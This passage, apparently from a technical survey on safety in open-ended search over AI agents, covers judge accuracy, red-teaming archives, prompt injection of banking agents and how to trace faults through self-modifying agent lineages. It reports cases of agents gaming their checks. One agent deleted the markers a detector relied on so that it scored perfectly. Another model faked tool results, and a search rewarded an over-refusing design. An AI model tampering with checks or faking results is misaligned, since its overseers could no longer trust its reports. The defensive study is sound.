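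The catch rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 83 unsafe responses without memory. Catching 79 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 88 to 99 per cent. The judge in the example could therefore miss 12 of the 100 unsafe entries instead of five. A firmer figure requires several hundred unsafe examples, which are hard to collect for a rare hazard and impossible for an unknown one.

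Judges can do very well on clear cases. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of whether coding agents cheat on programming problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no cheating that the researchers knew of. They expect larger programs with more complex aims to be harder to judge, and cite other work in which judges did worse.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for four judges that specialise in safety. On average, they did only slightly better than chance at matching 6,642 human labels on responses from language models under attack. This overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the set contained only responses that another automatic judge had already labelled harmful, so most of the easy cases were missing. But a search produces difficult cases too, especially if it selects candidates that earlier screens have passed.

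It's also hard to predict which kind of mistake a judge will make. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* raised many false alarms and missed little. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, three of the model judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, misses were 5 to 20 times as frequent as false alarms, depending on its instructions. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares safety judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese questions and finds that none was best on every measure. A published accuracy figure is therefore a weak basis for choosing a judge. A team should have people label some of its own candidates, including ones the judge approved, and repeat this as the search progresses.

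### Judges inside the fitness function

So far the judge has looked at candidates that the search produced for other reasons. If its verdict becomes part of the fitness score, the search will also find candidates that exploit the judge's mistakes.

Wahi describes an early prototype in which one language model rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. The average error started at 0.96 points. The second model then replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the first model wrote ordinary prose with no ratings in it, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because the experts' average was closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the first model had originally given, the error fell to 0.92, and the system chose the version with the placeholder as its best.

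Every part of that system worked as designed. A reviewer would have noticed that the guide was gone by opening the winning entry, but not from the scores alone, which showed a small improvement.

Breeding spreads such mistakes. Suppose the judge misses one controller that shoves people, and the controller becomes an elite in the full grid of 400 cells. If it stays there for 100,000 evaluations, it will have about 250 offspring. If a fifth of them inherit both the shoving and whatever misled the judge, the judge will miss about 50 more controllers. The judge's 95 per cent catch rate no longer applies, because it came from a population in which few controllers could mislead the judge in that way.

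Checking the fitness function for loopholes in advance helps, but not enough. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes a critique agent that looks for known loopholes before a search starts. It was good at finding the common ones, but programs still often cheated during the searches. In one user's run, for example, a program created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Novelty measures can also be gamed. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), who built *OMNI*, a system that uses language models to pick interesting tasks for an agent, warn that an agent can satisfy a novelty measure with many solutions that differ only trivially.

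*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends building security checks into candidate selection, because a score that ignores permission violations will keep rewarding them. The paper is right that leaving safety out of selection is worse, but a pass-or-fail check also puts pressure on the search, because only candidates that pass have offspring. The paper adds that the judge's blind spots may grow if a team updates it using candidates it selected earlier.

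A sensible compromise is to use mechanical checks and one judge inside the search, and to keep another judge and some test cases outside it. Wahi's system raises a warning when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out cases. A team could compare its two judges in the same way. If the inside judge approves more and more candidates that the outside judge rejects, the search has probably learned to exploit the inside judge. The outside judge stops being useful for this comparison once people start adjusting the search to raise its approval rate.

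### Archives built for safety work

Some quality-diversity searches look for hazards on purpose. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. Their archive is a 10 × 10 grid, with risk categories such as criminal planning or self-harm on one axis and prompt styles on the other. A judge model compares the answer to a new prompt with the answer to the prompt already in that cell, and the archive keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer.

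After 2,000 iterations, each archive had a prompt in all 100 cells. As judged by GPT-4, about 92 per cent of the prompts worked against two Llama models and 98 per cent against two other models. The grid made it easy to see which risks a model handled badly, which is what a reviewer would want from an archive.

The archives also helped make a model safer. Samvelyan and colleagues made 15 of them against one Llama model, used 12 to train the model to refuse, and kept three for testing. After the training, the success rate of the 300 test prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent according to one judge, and from 95 to 0.7 per cent according to another. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. People agreed with each other on only 83 per cent of such verdicts, and with GPT-4 on 81 per cent, but disagreement between judges can't explain a drop this large.

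However, when the researchers ran a new search against the repaired model, 39 per cent of the new prompts worked. The 300 test prompts came from searches against the old model, so they mostly measured whether the training had fixed the old weaknesses. The new search found other weaknesses in the same ten categories of risk.

*OpenART* (2026) extends this kind of search from single prompts to whole simulated workplaces. It reports results for 75 combinations of a language model and an agent built around it. The choice of model accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in attack success rates, and the choice of agent for about 25 per cent. Changing the code around a model can therefore make it noticeably safer or less safe.

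*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) searched for such code with safety as an explicit goal. Each candidate is a scaffold, a program that combines several calls to a language model into one system. AgentBreeder groups scaffolds by the similarity of their names and code. In each group, it picks parents from the scaffolds that no other scaffold beats on both capability and safety. It keeps every scaffold it produces, so its population is also a complete list of candidates. Each run began with seven human-designed scaffolds and added ten new ones in each of 20 generations.

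Rosser and Foerster report an average improvement of 79.4 per cent on a safety benchmark, relative to the safest starting design. That design scored 40.8, and the three chosen designs averaged 73.2, an increase of about 32 points.

| Capability test used in the run | Safety score of the chosen design | Increase over 40.8 | Its capability score | Best capability score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
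| Reading comprehension | 86.0 | 111% | 62.0 | 78.0 |
| General knowledge | 84.4 | 107% | 84.0 | 81.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 49.2 | 21% | 36.8 | 32.4 |

The runs behind this average varied widely. In the first, the safest design scored 16 points lower on reading comprehension than the best starting design, so Rosser and Foerster's claim that the search maintained or improved capability is true only of the second and third runs. The third run produced a design that reached a safety score of 95.2 by refusing to answer. It scored only 49.6 on a test of helpfulness, where the starting designs scored about 86. The researchers excluded it and chose a design with a safety score of 49.2.

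They also ran the search with the safety score reversed, so that it rewarded harmful answers. The most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for the worst starting design. This difference is within the margins of error, so it only weakly supports their conclusion that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find. The harmful scaffold's reading score was in the normal range, so a reviewer could not have identified it from the capability results.

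*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search designed to avoid the problem of refusals. It rejects safety improvements that come from completing fewer tasks. It also looks for new tests that expose weaknesses in its best designs, then uses those tests to improve them. The search can find unforeseen ways to fail, but it still relies on the benchmark's existing definition of failure.

The same limit applies to the other safety archives. Rainbow Teaming's archive has cells for ten kinds of risk, all listed in advance by people. Its second judge counted a prompt as successful only if the answer was harmful in the cell's own category. GPT-4 judged whether an answer was unsafe in general, so it could notice a harm that nobody had listed, but only one it already recognised as harmful. These archives are good evidence that search can find many examples of a named hazard and that training on the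 examples helps, but they provide little evidence about hazards nobody has named. In the permission experiment, which is closer to that case, 22 of 24 programs from one model had passed every test that anyone had thought to run.

### Selective discovery

Screening normally deals with dangerous candidates that the search has already produced, but it would be better if the search never produced them. Ecoffet and colleagues call this selective discovery and propose a benchmark for it, based on the Innovation Engine, the image search with a cell for each kind of object. The algorithm would receive lists of desired and forbidden cells, and would have to find excellent images for all the desired cells without ever finding a good one for a forbidden cell. They also suggest a simpler test for novelty search, which is to find as many different behaviours as possible without ever running a robot that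 crashes into a wall.

Ecoffet and colleagues think the algorithm might use the meanings of the labels. For example, if "revolver" were forbidden, it could avoid breeding from images that resemble a rifle. We don't know whether this works, because nobody seems to have published a test of either benchmark since 2020.

Screening is easier when running a bad candidate does no harm. A search that must avoid pictures of a forbidden object can evaluate poor attempts, detect what they resemble and steer away from the object, because making such a picture is harmless in itself. If a robot must never crash, the algorithm has to predict a crash from the settings alone, before the run.

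"Never" is also a very strict standard for a long search. If each evaluation has a chance p of being catastrophic, the chance of completing N evaluations without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95 per cent chance of completing a million evaluations without one, p can be no more than about 1 in 20 million. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is catastrophic, the screen before evaluation would have to catch 99.95 per cent of the catastrophic candidates to meet that limit. A screen that catches 95 per cent would let through about five for every million candidates screened. Selective discovery is thus more realistic for short searches, or for hazards that a simple rule can exclude in advance.

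Avoiding a forbidden region can also help the search. *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems* (2019) applies the algorithm to mathematical problems in which some solutions violate the constraints. Even on the problems where MAP-Elites reliably found permitted solutions, they were usually several orders of magnitude worse than those of a leading specialised method. The researchers suspect that MAP-Elites spent too many evaluations on solutions that violated the constraints. The specialised method, however, tolerates small violations early on and gradually becomes stricter. This is fine for a mathematical problem, but it would be unacceptable in a search where a small violation can injure someone.

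### Staying close to safe designs

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a fixed distance of behaviours that people already know to be safe. If K is the set of known safe behaviours and b(x) is the behaviour of candidate x, the search would accept x only if

dist(b(x), k) ≤ ε for at least one k in K.

Suppose reviewers have approved one delivery robot controller in speed bin 5 and height bin 6, and ε is 2 bins. The search can then use 13 of the 400 cells. When reviewers approve a controller at the edge of this area, the area grows. Reaching speed bin 19 would take at least seven rounds of approval, because each round adds at most two bins.

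This gives people control over how fast the search moves into unfamiliar territory. But it has the same weakness as screening by cell. A controller that shoves people can have the same speed and height as a careful one, so the distance has to include something related to the hazard. The search also can't measure b(x) until it has run the candidate, so it would need to predict the behaviour to prevent harm during evaluation.

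Sheth and colleagues list some of the statistical methods for screening candidates before they are run. One approach estimates both the risk of an untried candidate and the uncertainty of that estimate, and allows a run only if even a pessimistic estimate of the risk is below the limit. These methods work best when similar settings have similar effects, but changing one character of a program can completely change what it does.

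A complexity budget limits how much a candidate may differ from its parent. Wahi's system does something similar by allowing only a small number of edits at a time. This makes each step easier to check, but with a budget of 20 lines per edit, a program can still differ from its ancestor by 1,000 lines after 50 edits. A reviewer who approved each edit may never have considered the program as a whole. A team could also limit the total change since the last full review.

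The biggest drawback of forbidding any region is that it may contain stepping stones, candidates that are useless or dangerous in themselves but lead to something valuable. Suppose a team forbids body heights in bins 9 to 11, because the robot's tray would be level with a child's head. The best controllers for climbing kerbs are in bin 15. If a mutation rarely changes the height by more than two bins, a search that starts below bin 9 will almost never reach them.

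Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the importance of stepping stones in a search for trivia questions that a language model answers wrongly. The normal search filled 97 per cent of its cells. A version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90 per cent, and its questions were less effective. In the search for harmful prompts, results were also worse when the algorithm altered each prompt only within its own cell, so material from one category was helping in others. These experiments removed all stepping stones, or all movement between cells, so they don't show how much a search would lose if only one region were forbidden. It could lose almost nothing, or it could lose the whole result if that region is the only route to it.

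In a sealed simulation, the team can avoid much of this drawback by letting the search breed from dangerous controllers and screening strictly before release. In the example, the search could pass through bins 9 to 11 in simulation, and the robot would still never use a controller from those bins near a child. But the descendants might inherit other faults, and the archive would contain working versions of the dangerous designs. On physical robots, the team could instead start a second search above the forbidden heights, if it already has a safe controller there.

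### The archive as a hazard

An archive of dangerous designs is useful to people who want to cause harm. The prompts in the Rainbow Teaming archives worked on models other than those they were developed against, on average about half as often as on the original. The rate varied from 1 to 93 per cent across pairs of models, and reached 66 per cent on GPT-4o, which none of the searches had targeted. Someone who stole an archive would therefore not need access to the original model to use it.

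The best-known warning comes from drug discovery. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes a computational thought experiment in which they changed their company's software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them, and making a weapon would take much more than a prediction. But they had built the software to find medicines, and producing the list took only a small change, of the same kind as AgentBreeder's reversed safety score.

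Screening results make a stolen log more dangerous, because the thief can use them to find unsafe entries faster. In the log with 100 unsafe entries among a million, someone reading at random would go through about 9,900 entries before finding an unsafe one, which would take 1,650 hours at ten minutes each. Someone using the judge's flags would go through about 105, which would take less than 18 hours. The thief's task is also easier than the reviewers', because the thief needs only one working design and the reviewers have to find all 100 unsafe entries.

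Ecoffet and colleagues point to two fields with experience of this problem. Computer security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and people who study defences against biological weapons have to balance secrecy against giving communities the safety information they need. A team running a search could share behaviour descriptors and verdicts widely but give only a few people access to the runnable designs and the list of flags.

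Deleting the runnable designs would be safer still, but then nobody could test them again. In the permission experiment, old test results kept unsafe programs in first place, and the researchers could correct the rankings only because the archives still contained runnable programs. A team could reasonably delete designs whose danger is already clear and keep the doubtful ones under restricted access, because a new test might change their verdicts.

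## Tracing an unsafe change through the lineage of self-modifying agents

Some unsafe candidates will pass every screen. When somebody notices one later, the team has to find the change that made it unsafe, because related candidates may contain the same change. Coding agents that rewrite themselves are the best place to study this, since their developers publish the code changes and have traced at least one fault through them.

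### How the Darwin Gödel Machine records changes

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code, but the language model inside them never changes. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and each working child it already has lowers it.
2. Analyse the parent's code and test logs, propose one general improvement, and have the parent edit its own code to make it.
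3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and if it then scores over 40 per cent and ranks in the top two, on another 140.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from public projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 iterations.

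Zhang and colleagues store each archived agent with a link to its parent and a list of the lines removed from and added to the parent's code. For example, the original agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The edit that produced agent 24 added a command that replaces a single passage and fails if the passage occurs more than once. A programmer could read this edit in a few minutes. Many later agents descend from agent 24, so a fault in that edit could have spread through much of the archive.

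The selection rule affects how fast a fault spreads. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a similar rule, in which an agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score from 0 to 1, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is its number of working children. Suppose the three best scores are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so m is 0.45. A childless agent that scores 0.50 has a weight of 0.62, and one that scores 0.20 has a weight of 0.08. The better agent is therefore about eight times as likely to become a parent, and it keeps some advantage until it has seven children. An agent that gets its high score by cheating has the same advantage.

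### The agent that disabled a detector

The fault that Zhang and colleagues traced came from an experiment on faked tool use. When the conversation history grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model in these agents, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using any tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and said that this speed was expected, although it had not run any tests. According to Sakana AI, these invented results stayed in the agent's history, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

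The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce faked tool use and ran it for 150 iterations. They tested each agent on only three programming tasks, since an agent that fakes tool use in one task will probably do so in others. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding this, and then up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

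Node 96 scored 1.67, or five of the six available points, and the researchers found no cheating in it. The agents in its lineage first improved their logging of tool calls to detect fakes better, and then tried several remedies. One remedy deleted a tool call from the model's text if no tool had run.

Node 114 scored the full 2.0 after only two edits. In the second, the agent removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector would find nothing even if the model was still faking tool use. The researchers concluded that node 114 had not solved the problem.

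The diff makes this clear to someone who knows how the detector works. It replaces the lines that logged each tool's name, input and result under the special markers with lines that log the same information under ordinary labels. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers. A reviewer who didn't know that the detector needed the markers would probably take the edit for harmless tidying, since the log still contains all the information.

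The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They report that the agents cheated more often when they could see the code, but don't say how much more often. Outside reviewers need the checking code to recognise an edit like node 114's, so a team should give it to them and keep it out of the agents' sandbox. This takes some care. In the system's ordinary runs on SWE-bench, for example, the model that proposed improvements could read the official tests for the task it was analysing, although the agents couldn't read them while solving the task.

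### How much the case proves

The lineage did help people find this fault, as Sakana AI says, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The run produced only 150 new agents. The cheat had the highest score, so it was an obvious agent to inspect. The reviewers had to read only two edits, and they had designed the detector themselves.

Suppose a different agent, with 20 edits in its lineage, had raised its score from 1.0 to 1.3 by cheating. Reviewers who inspected only the ten best agents would probably have missed the cheating. They could have read all 150 code differences in 25 hours, at ten minutes each, but would still have had to recognise the important one. The agents also ran on a language model from 2024, and a stronger model could probably hide such a change better, for example by spreading it over several edits.

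The record helped explain the fault, but only after the search had tested node 114, given it the top score and added it to the archive, where that score made it a likely parent. Keeping it out would have required a check before admission, such as a rule that rejects any edit to the marker code.

A second test can sometimes expose cheating without anyone reading code. Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent from the SWE-bench search on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks not used in that search. It scored 28.9 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. An agent that had only learned to exploit SWE-bench's scoring would probably not have improved this much. Similarly, a second detector kept outside the search could expose faked tool use.

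### Agents that edit how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change the human-written instructions for proposing improvements. *Hyperagents* removes this limit. Each candidate combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both. The meta agent's starting instruction is to modify any part of the code. The agents can edit their prompts, tools, memory, logging and error handling, but not the scoring code, the test data, the language model or the number of iterations. They also can't change the rule for choosing parents, except in one experiment.

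Faults are harder to trace in this design, because an edit to the meta agent may do no harm itself but lead to bad edits several generations later. One experiment suggests that such delayed effects can be large. The researchers started a search on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, with candidates from earlier searches on reviewing research papers and training robots. All the starting agents scored about zero on the new task.

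| What the new search took from the old one | Improvement after 50 iterations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

The meta agent had therefore learned something general about making good edits. A tendency to make bad edits seems likely to pass down a lineage in the same way, though nobody has tested this. If it does, a reviewer who finds the edit that introduced a fault may have to go back several generations to find the earlier edit that changed how the agents write edits.

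In the experiment with an editable selection rule, the newest agent chose the parents for the next generation. It could therefore affect lineages in which it was not an ancestor, and the parent links would not show this. In all five runs, the agents replaced random selection with more elaborate rules within a few iterations.

Some agents also wrote their own record-keeping tools without being told to. One, a performance tracker, saves every generation's score and compares the average of the last five with the average of the five before. Another stores conclusions and plans. In one run, an agent noted there that generation 66 had accepted 94 per cent of the research papers it reviewed and was right only 52 per cent of the time. The agent attributed this to changes in generation 65 that over-corrected an earlier fault.

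A note like this could save a reviewer hours of reading, but it contains an agent's opinion about the cause that nobody else has checked. The memory tool is also a poor audit log because it stores only one value under each name, so an agent that saves a new note under an old name erases the old note.

The researchers' own log is separate from these tools. They warn that people may not be able to audit such systems fast enough, and they expect that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible. They suggest that safety will then depend partly on how much people are willing to trust systems without checking everything they do.

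### Who controls the log

Node 114 could get a false result past the detector because the detector relied on a log written by code the agent could edit. The researchers could still find out what had happened because the archive was outside the agent's control. Any record used to check a self-modifying agent needs to be outside that agent's control too.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. It recommends that only the software running the agent should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should allow additions but not changes, or at least reveal any changes. This is good advice for an ordinary agent, but a hyperagent can edit its own logging code, so its log has to come from software it cannot edit.

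A hash chain is a common way to reveal changes to a log. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone later alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so anyone who checks the chain can detect the change. But a hash chain can't reveal events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start.

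*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. With so few cases, the outside log's true detection rate could be as low as about 90 per cent, but the difference is still very large.

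Suppose an agent sends a customer list to a stranger and leaves this out of its log. Its log would then be identical to the log of an agent that never sent the list, so checking the logs can't distinguish the two agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues from cases like this that one authenticated record of a forbidden action can be enough to show that an agent broke a rule, but showing that it never did requires independent records that would have captured any violation.

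Test results need protection too. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) warns that tampered evidence can make a change look like a verified improvement. It proposes storing fingerprints of the test records with the version of the software that judged them, and keeping that software separate from the agent. If someone later finds a mistake in one version of the tests, the team can look up every agent that passed that version.

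*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. In a case like node 114's, the rejected plans might show whether the agent had considered an honest solution first. If several agents work together, the document makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs consistent.

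### A sensible change that caused harm

A reviewer who knew the detector could see what was wrong with node 114's edit by reading it, but other harmful changes look like improvements even to a careful reader. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested three methods that let an agent learn from experience in a simulated online bank. SkillOpt writes a document of advice, Agent Workflow Memory writes step-by-step procedures, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from past successes and failures.

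The agents learned only from harmless tasks. Li and Zhu repeated the process three times, each time giving all three methods the same 22 examples. They withheld the final tests until the learning was over. These tests covered 15 types of task, with 135 ordinary cases and 405 attacks for each method. In an attack, the data the agent could look up, such as a file or a list of transactions, contained instructions from an attacker.

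The researchers recorded how often the agent read the attacker's text, how often the attack achieved its goal, and how often the account ended up with a change the user had not authorised. The last figure also includes failed attacks that did other damage, such as sending money to the wrong person.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks done correctly | Attacks read | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks with an unauthorised change |
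|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 74.1% | 82.0% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| SkillOpt | 83.7% | 94.3% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 59.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, as published | 31.9% | 29.9% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, with the format corrected | 75.6% | 90.9% | 57.5% | 71.4% |

A team that looked only at accuracy would have approved SkillOpt, which got almost 10 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks right. But unauthorised changes rose by about as much. To find the reason, Li and Zhu split the success rate of the attacks into two parts:

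attack success = share of attacks read × success rate among those read

The attack success rate is the share of attacks the agent read multiplied by the share of those that succeeded. It was 0.820 × 0.605 = 0.496 before learning and 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530 after SkillOpt. The agent became slightly better at resisting the attacks it read, but it read more of them. If it had read no more than before, the rate would have fallen to about 46 per cent.

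SkillOpt's documents contained more advice to check past transactions and relevant files before acting. This advice is sensible in a bank, and a reviewer who saw it in a code diff would probably approve it. It became dangerous because attackers could put text in those transactions and files. Li and Zhu did not test each piece of advice separately, so their explanation for the increase is plausible but unproven.

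The result for Agent Workflow Memory could have misled a team in a different way. Attacks rarely succeeded, but mainly because the agent did very little. Its learned procedures contained markup from another system, and in 380 of 540 runs the agent copied this format, writing its actions as text that the bank's software ignored. When the researchers removed only the markup, the agent worked again and became more vulnerable than before it had learned anything. They could isolate the cause because they had saved the procedures and could rerun them with one change.

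They also checked the benchmark's own tests before using them and found that 4 of the 16 were faulty, including one that accepted any answer. An archive of those tests' results would have contained wrong verdicts, however well the team protected it from tampering.

The study used one language model, one simulated bank and a single round of learning, so it doesn't show what would happen over hundreds of generations. ReasoningBank's results also show that performance can improve without attacks succeeding more often. But SkillOpt's increase in unauthorised changes appeared in all three repetitions, and the accuracy figures didn't reflect it.

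### Finding the responsible edit

If a team has a reliable test for a fault and has saved every version of the agent, it can look for the responsible edit by repeatedly halving the lineage. Suppose the last agent in a lineage of 30 edits leaks data and the original agent doesn't. The team tests the version produced by edit 15. If that version leaks, the search continues among the first 15 edits; if not, it continues among the last 15. Five tests are enough to narrow the search to one edit, provided the fault doesn't disappear and return.

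A binary search through the lineage finds the edit after which the fault first appeared, but that edit may be only part of the cause. If a leak requires both the 4th and the 19th edits, the search finds only the 19th. The 4th then stays in the lineage's other descendants, where a later edit could combine with it to cause the leak again.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, found that changes to agents combine in complicated ways. They used four methods to improve two starting agents on two sets of tasks, one in banking and one in computing, which gave 16 lineages. They ran the starting agents and the best agent from each lineage eight times on every task. For eight lineages, they also picked out two groups of related changes and added each group separately to the starting agent. The table gives average success rates for two of these lineages, both produced by the method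 from *Hyperagents*.

| Agent | Computing tasks | Banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 69.9% | 30.3% |
| With the first group of changes | 69.1% | 37.2% |
| With the second group of changes | 68.0% | 36.5% |
| Complete improved agent | 72.6% | 36.9% |

On the computing tasks, neither group helped by itself, but the complete agent did better. On the banking tasks, each group alone produced roughly the full gain. Success rates typically varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between runs, so the differences on the computing tasks could be partly chance. The gains on the banking tasks are probably too large for that.

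These were improvements, but faults could combine in the same ways. If either of two changes is enough to cause a leak, removing only one won't stop it, so a reviewer who removes one change at a time could wrongly conclude that neither is responsible.

Testing combinations of edits quickly becomes expensive. On the banking tasks, eight runs of all 97 tasks cost about $600 for one of the starting agents. At that price, a binary search through a lineage of 30 edits would take five tests and cost about $3,000, while removing each edit in turn would cost about $18,000. Removing every possible pair would take 435 tests and cost about $260,000. Later code often depends on earlier edits, so some of these tests would fail for reasons unrelated to the unsafe change.

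Chance also makes it hard to attribute a single failure to an edit. All 16 improved agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had never solved, but failed every time on others that it had solved. In one lineage, the agent lost ten tasks in this way even though its average success rose by 5.2 percentage points. Some of these losses would have occurred without any edits, because an agent with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task has about a 25 per cent chance of solving it at least once in one set of eight runs and never in the next.

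In Li and Zhu's experiments, SkillOpt's agents failed 10 ordinary cases that the original agent had got right. But the original agent's own results also differed in 10 of 135 comparisons between repetitions, so Li and Zhu don't attribute any individual failure to the learning.

Archived runs can still be useful for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues compared detailed records for 22 cases in which an agent's success on a task had changed a lot, and could usually describe what the agent was doing differently, such as stopping too early or no longer preserving a file it needed. They also built EvoAudit, a tool that analyses archived runs and suggests changes to the search method. When they applied its suggestions to one of the four methods, the resulting agents were more reliable in all four settings. In three settings, these agents lost fewer of the tasks that the starting agent could solve, and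 in the fourth they lost the same number.

Eight experts reviewed EvoAudit's four proposed changes, and on average nearly seven of them thought each change was worth testing. But the experts judged proposals for improving a search and did not have to find a hidden fault. Wang and colleagues state that neither better scores nor the experts' approval shows that an agent is safe to use. A much more informative experiment would be to plant unsafe edits in long lineages and measure how many of them reviewers find.

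Sheth and colleagues object that open-ended AI makes outcomes hard to reproduce and causes hard to identify. The evidence best supports the first point. Li and Zhu ran SkillOpt three times from the same starting agent, and the success rate of attacks changed by −7.4, +7.3 and +10.4 percentage points. If a team removed a suspicious edit and reran the search, one safer result would therefore prove little about the edit. The team would need many repetitions, and a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

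The objection is weaker for an agent the team has already saved. Li and Zhu used separate software to replay the recorded tool calls from 3,865 runs and got the same verdict on every one. They could also change one part of a saved procedure and measure the effect. With records like these, a team can establish what an agent did, and often which part of its code was responsible, even if it can't reproduce the search that produced it. That is usually enough to decide whether to keep the agent, but not whether another search would be safe, because a new run could reach the same fault through different edits.

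## Removing a discovery and its descendants

When a team decides to remove a candidate, "rollback" can mean any of four operations. Each requires a different record, so a team that can perform one can't necessarily perform the others.

| Operation | Record it needs | What it leaves behind or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the entry | The entry itself | Leaves descendants, copied ideas and outside effects |
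| Deleting its descendants | All parents of every candidate, plus every prompt and shared note | Leaves anything that spread by a route nobody recorded |
| Restoring an earlier snapshot | A complete copy of the search from before the candidate appeared | Loses all later work, good or bad, and leaves outside effects |
| Reversing effects outside the archive | A list of every outside action and of everything released | Leaves whatever nobody can undo |

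Suppose the delivery robot's search has run for 700,000 evaluations when somebody notices that a controller from evaluation 412,000 shoves people. Deleting its entry is quick but leaves any descendants in the grid. Restoring the copy of the grid from evaluation 410,000 removes the controller and all its descendants, but it also discards the results of 290,000 evaluations, most of which may have had nothing to do with the fault. Deleting only the controller and its descendants would keep the other results, but it requires parent links, which standard MAP-Elites doesn't store. None of these operations can undo injuries that a physical robot has already caused.

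A snapshot also has to cover more than the grid. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that software can correctly restore every recorded state of an agent and still leave it insecure, for instance because the outside world has changed. An agent restored to the moment before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again. A restored search also loses any tests and bans the team added after the snapshot, unless the team stores them separately.

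### The overwritten predecessor

Deleting an entry from a plain MAP-Elites archive doesn't restore the controllers it replaced or kept out. Suppose a careful controller that delivers 11.5 parcels an hour holds the cell for speed bin 14 and height bin 6. At evaluation 412,000, the shover delivers 12.0 and the algorithm overwrites the careful controller. Later, the algorithm discards a second careful controller for the same cell because it delivers only 11.9. When the team deletes the shover, the cell is empty and the archive contains neither careful controller.

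The copy from evaluation 410,000 still includes the controller that delivers 11.5. An evaluation log includes both, so the team can rerun the contest for the cell without the shover. If R is the set of candidates to remove, the new elite of cell c is

the fittest x in the log for which c(x) = c and x is not in R.

This takes one pass through the log and no new simulation. The same pass can repair many cells, which matters if the shover's descendants hold 60 of the 400 cells. But the replacements lost their original contests, so probably nobody has reviewed them. If shoving saves time, the runner-up may well be another shover. The team should screen each replacement before it can breed.

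### Rediscovery after deletion

If the team leaves the cell empty, MAP-Elites will accept the next candidate that lands there, however badly it performs. Before the deletion, a candidate had to deliver more than 12.0 parcels an hour to be accepted, but now a shover that delivers 9 would be accepted too. If a million evaluations are spread evenly over 400 cells, each cell receives a candidate about once every 400 evaluations, so the cell won't stay empty for long. The deleted controller may also have close relatives in neighbouring cells that can easily produce something similar.

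Even without those relatives, the chance of a shover holding the cell after another million evaluations would be the same as in a completely new search, about 57 per cent in the earlier example.

Some searches would even reward rediscovering what was removed. In their spiral experiments, Salehi and colleagues greatly improved coverage by favouring parents whose offspring land in empty cells. Under that rule, emptying a cell gives an advantage to the candidates most likely to refill it.

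In novelty search, deletion makes the deleted behaviour look new, because novelty is the mean distance to the k nearest stored behaviours. Suppose k is 3, the behaviour is a single number, and the archive contains 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.80. Leaving aside the current population, a candidate at 0.51 scores

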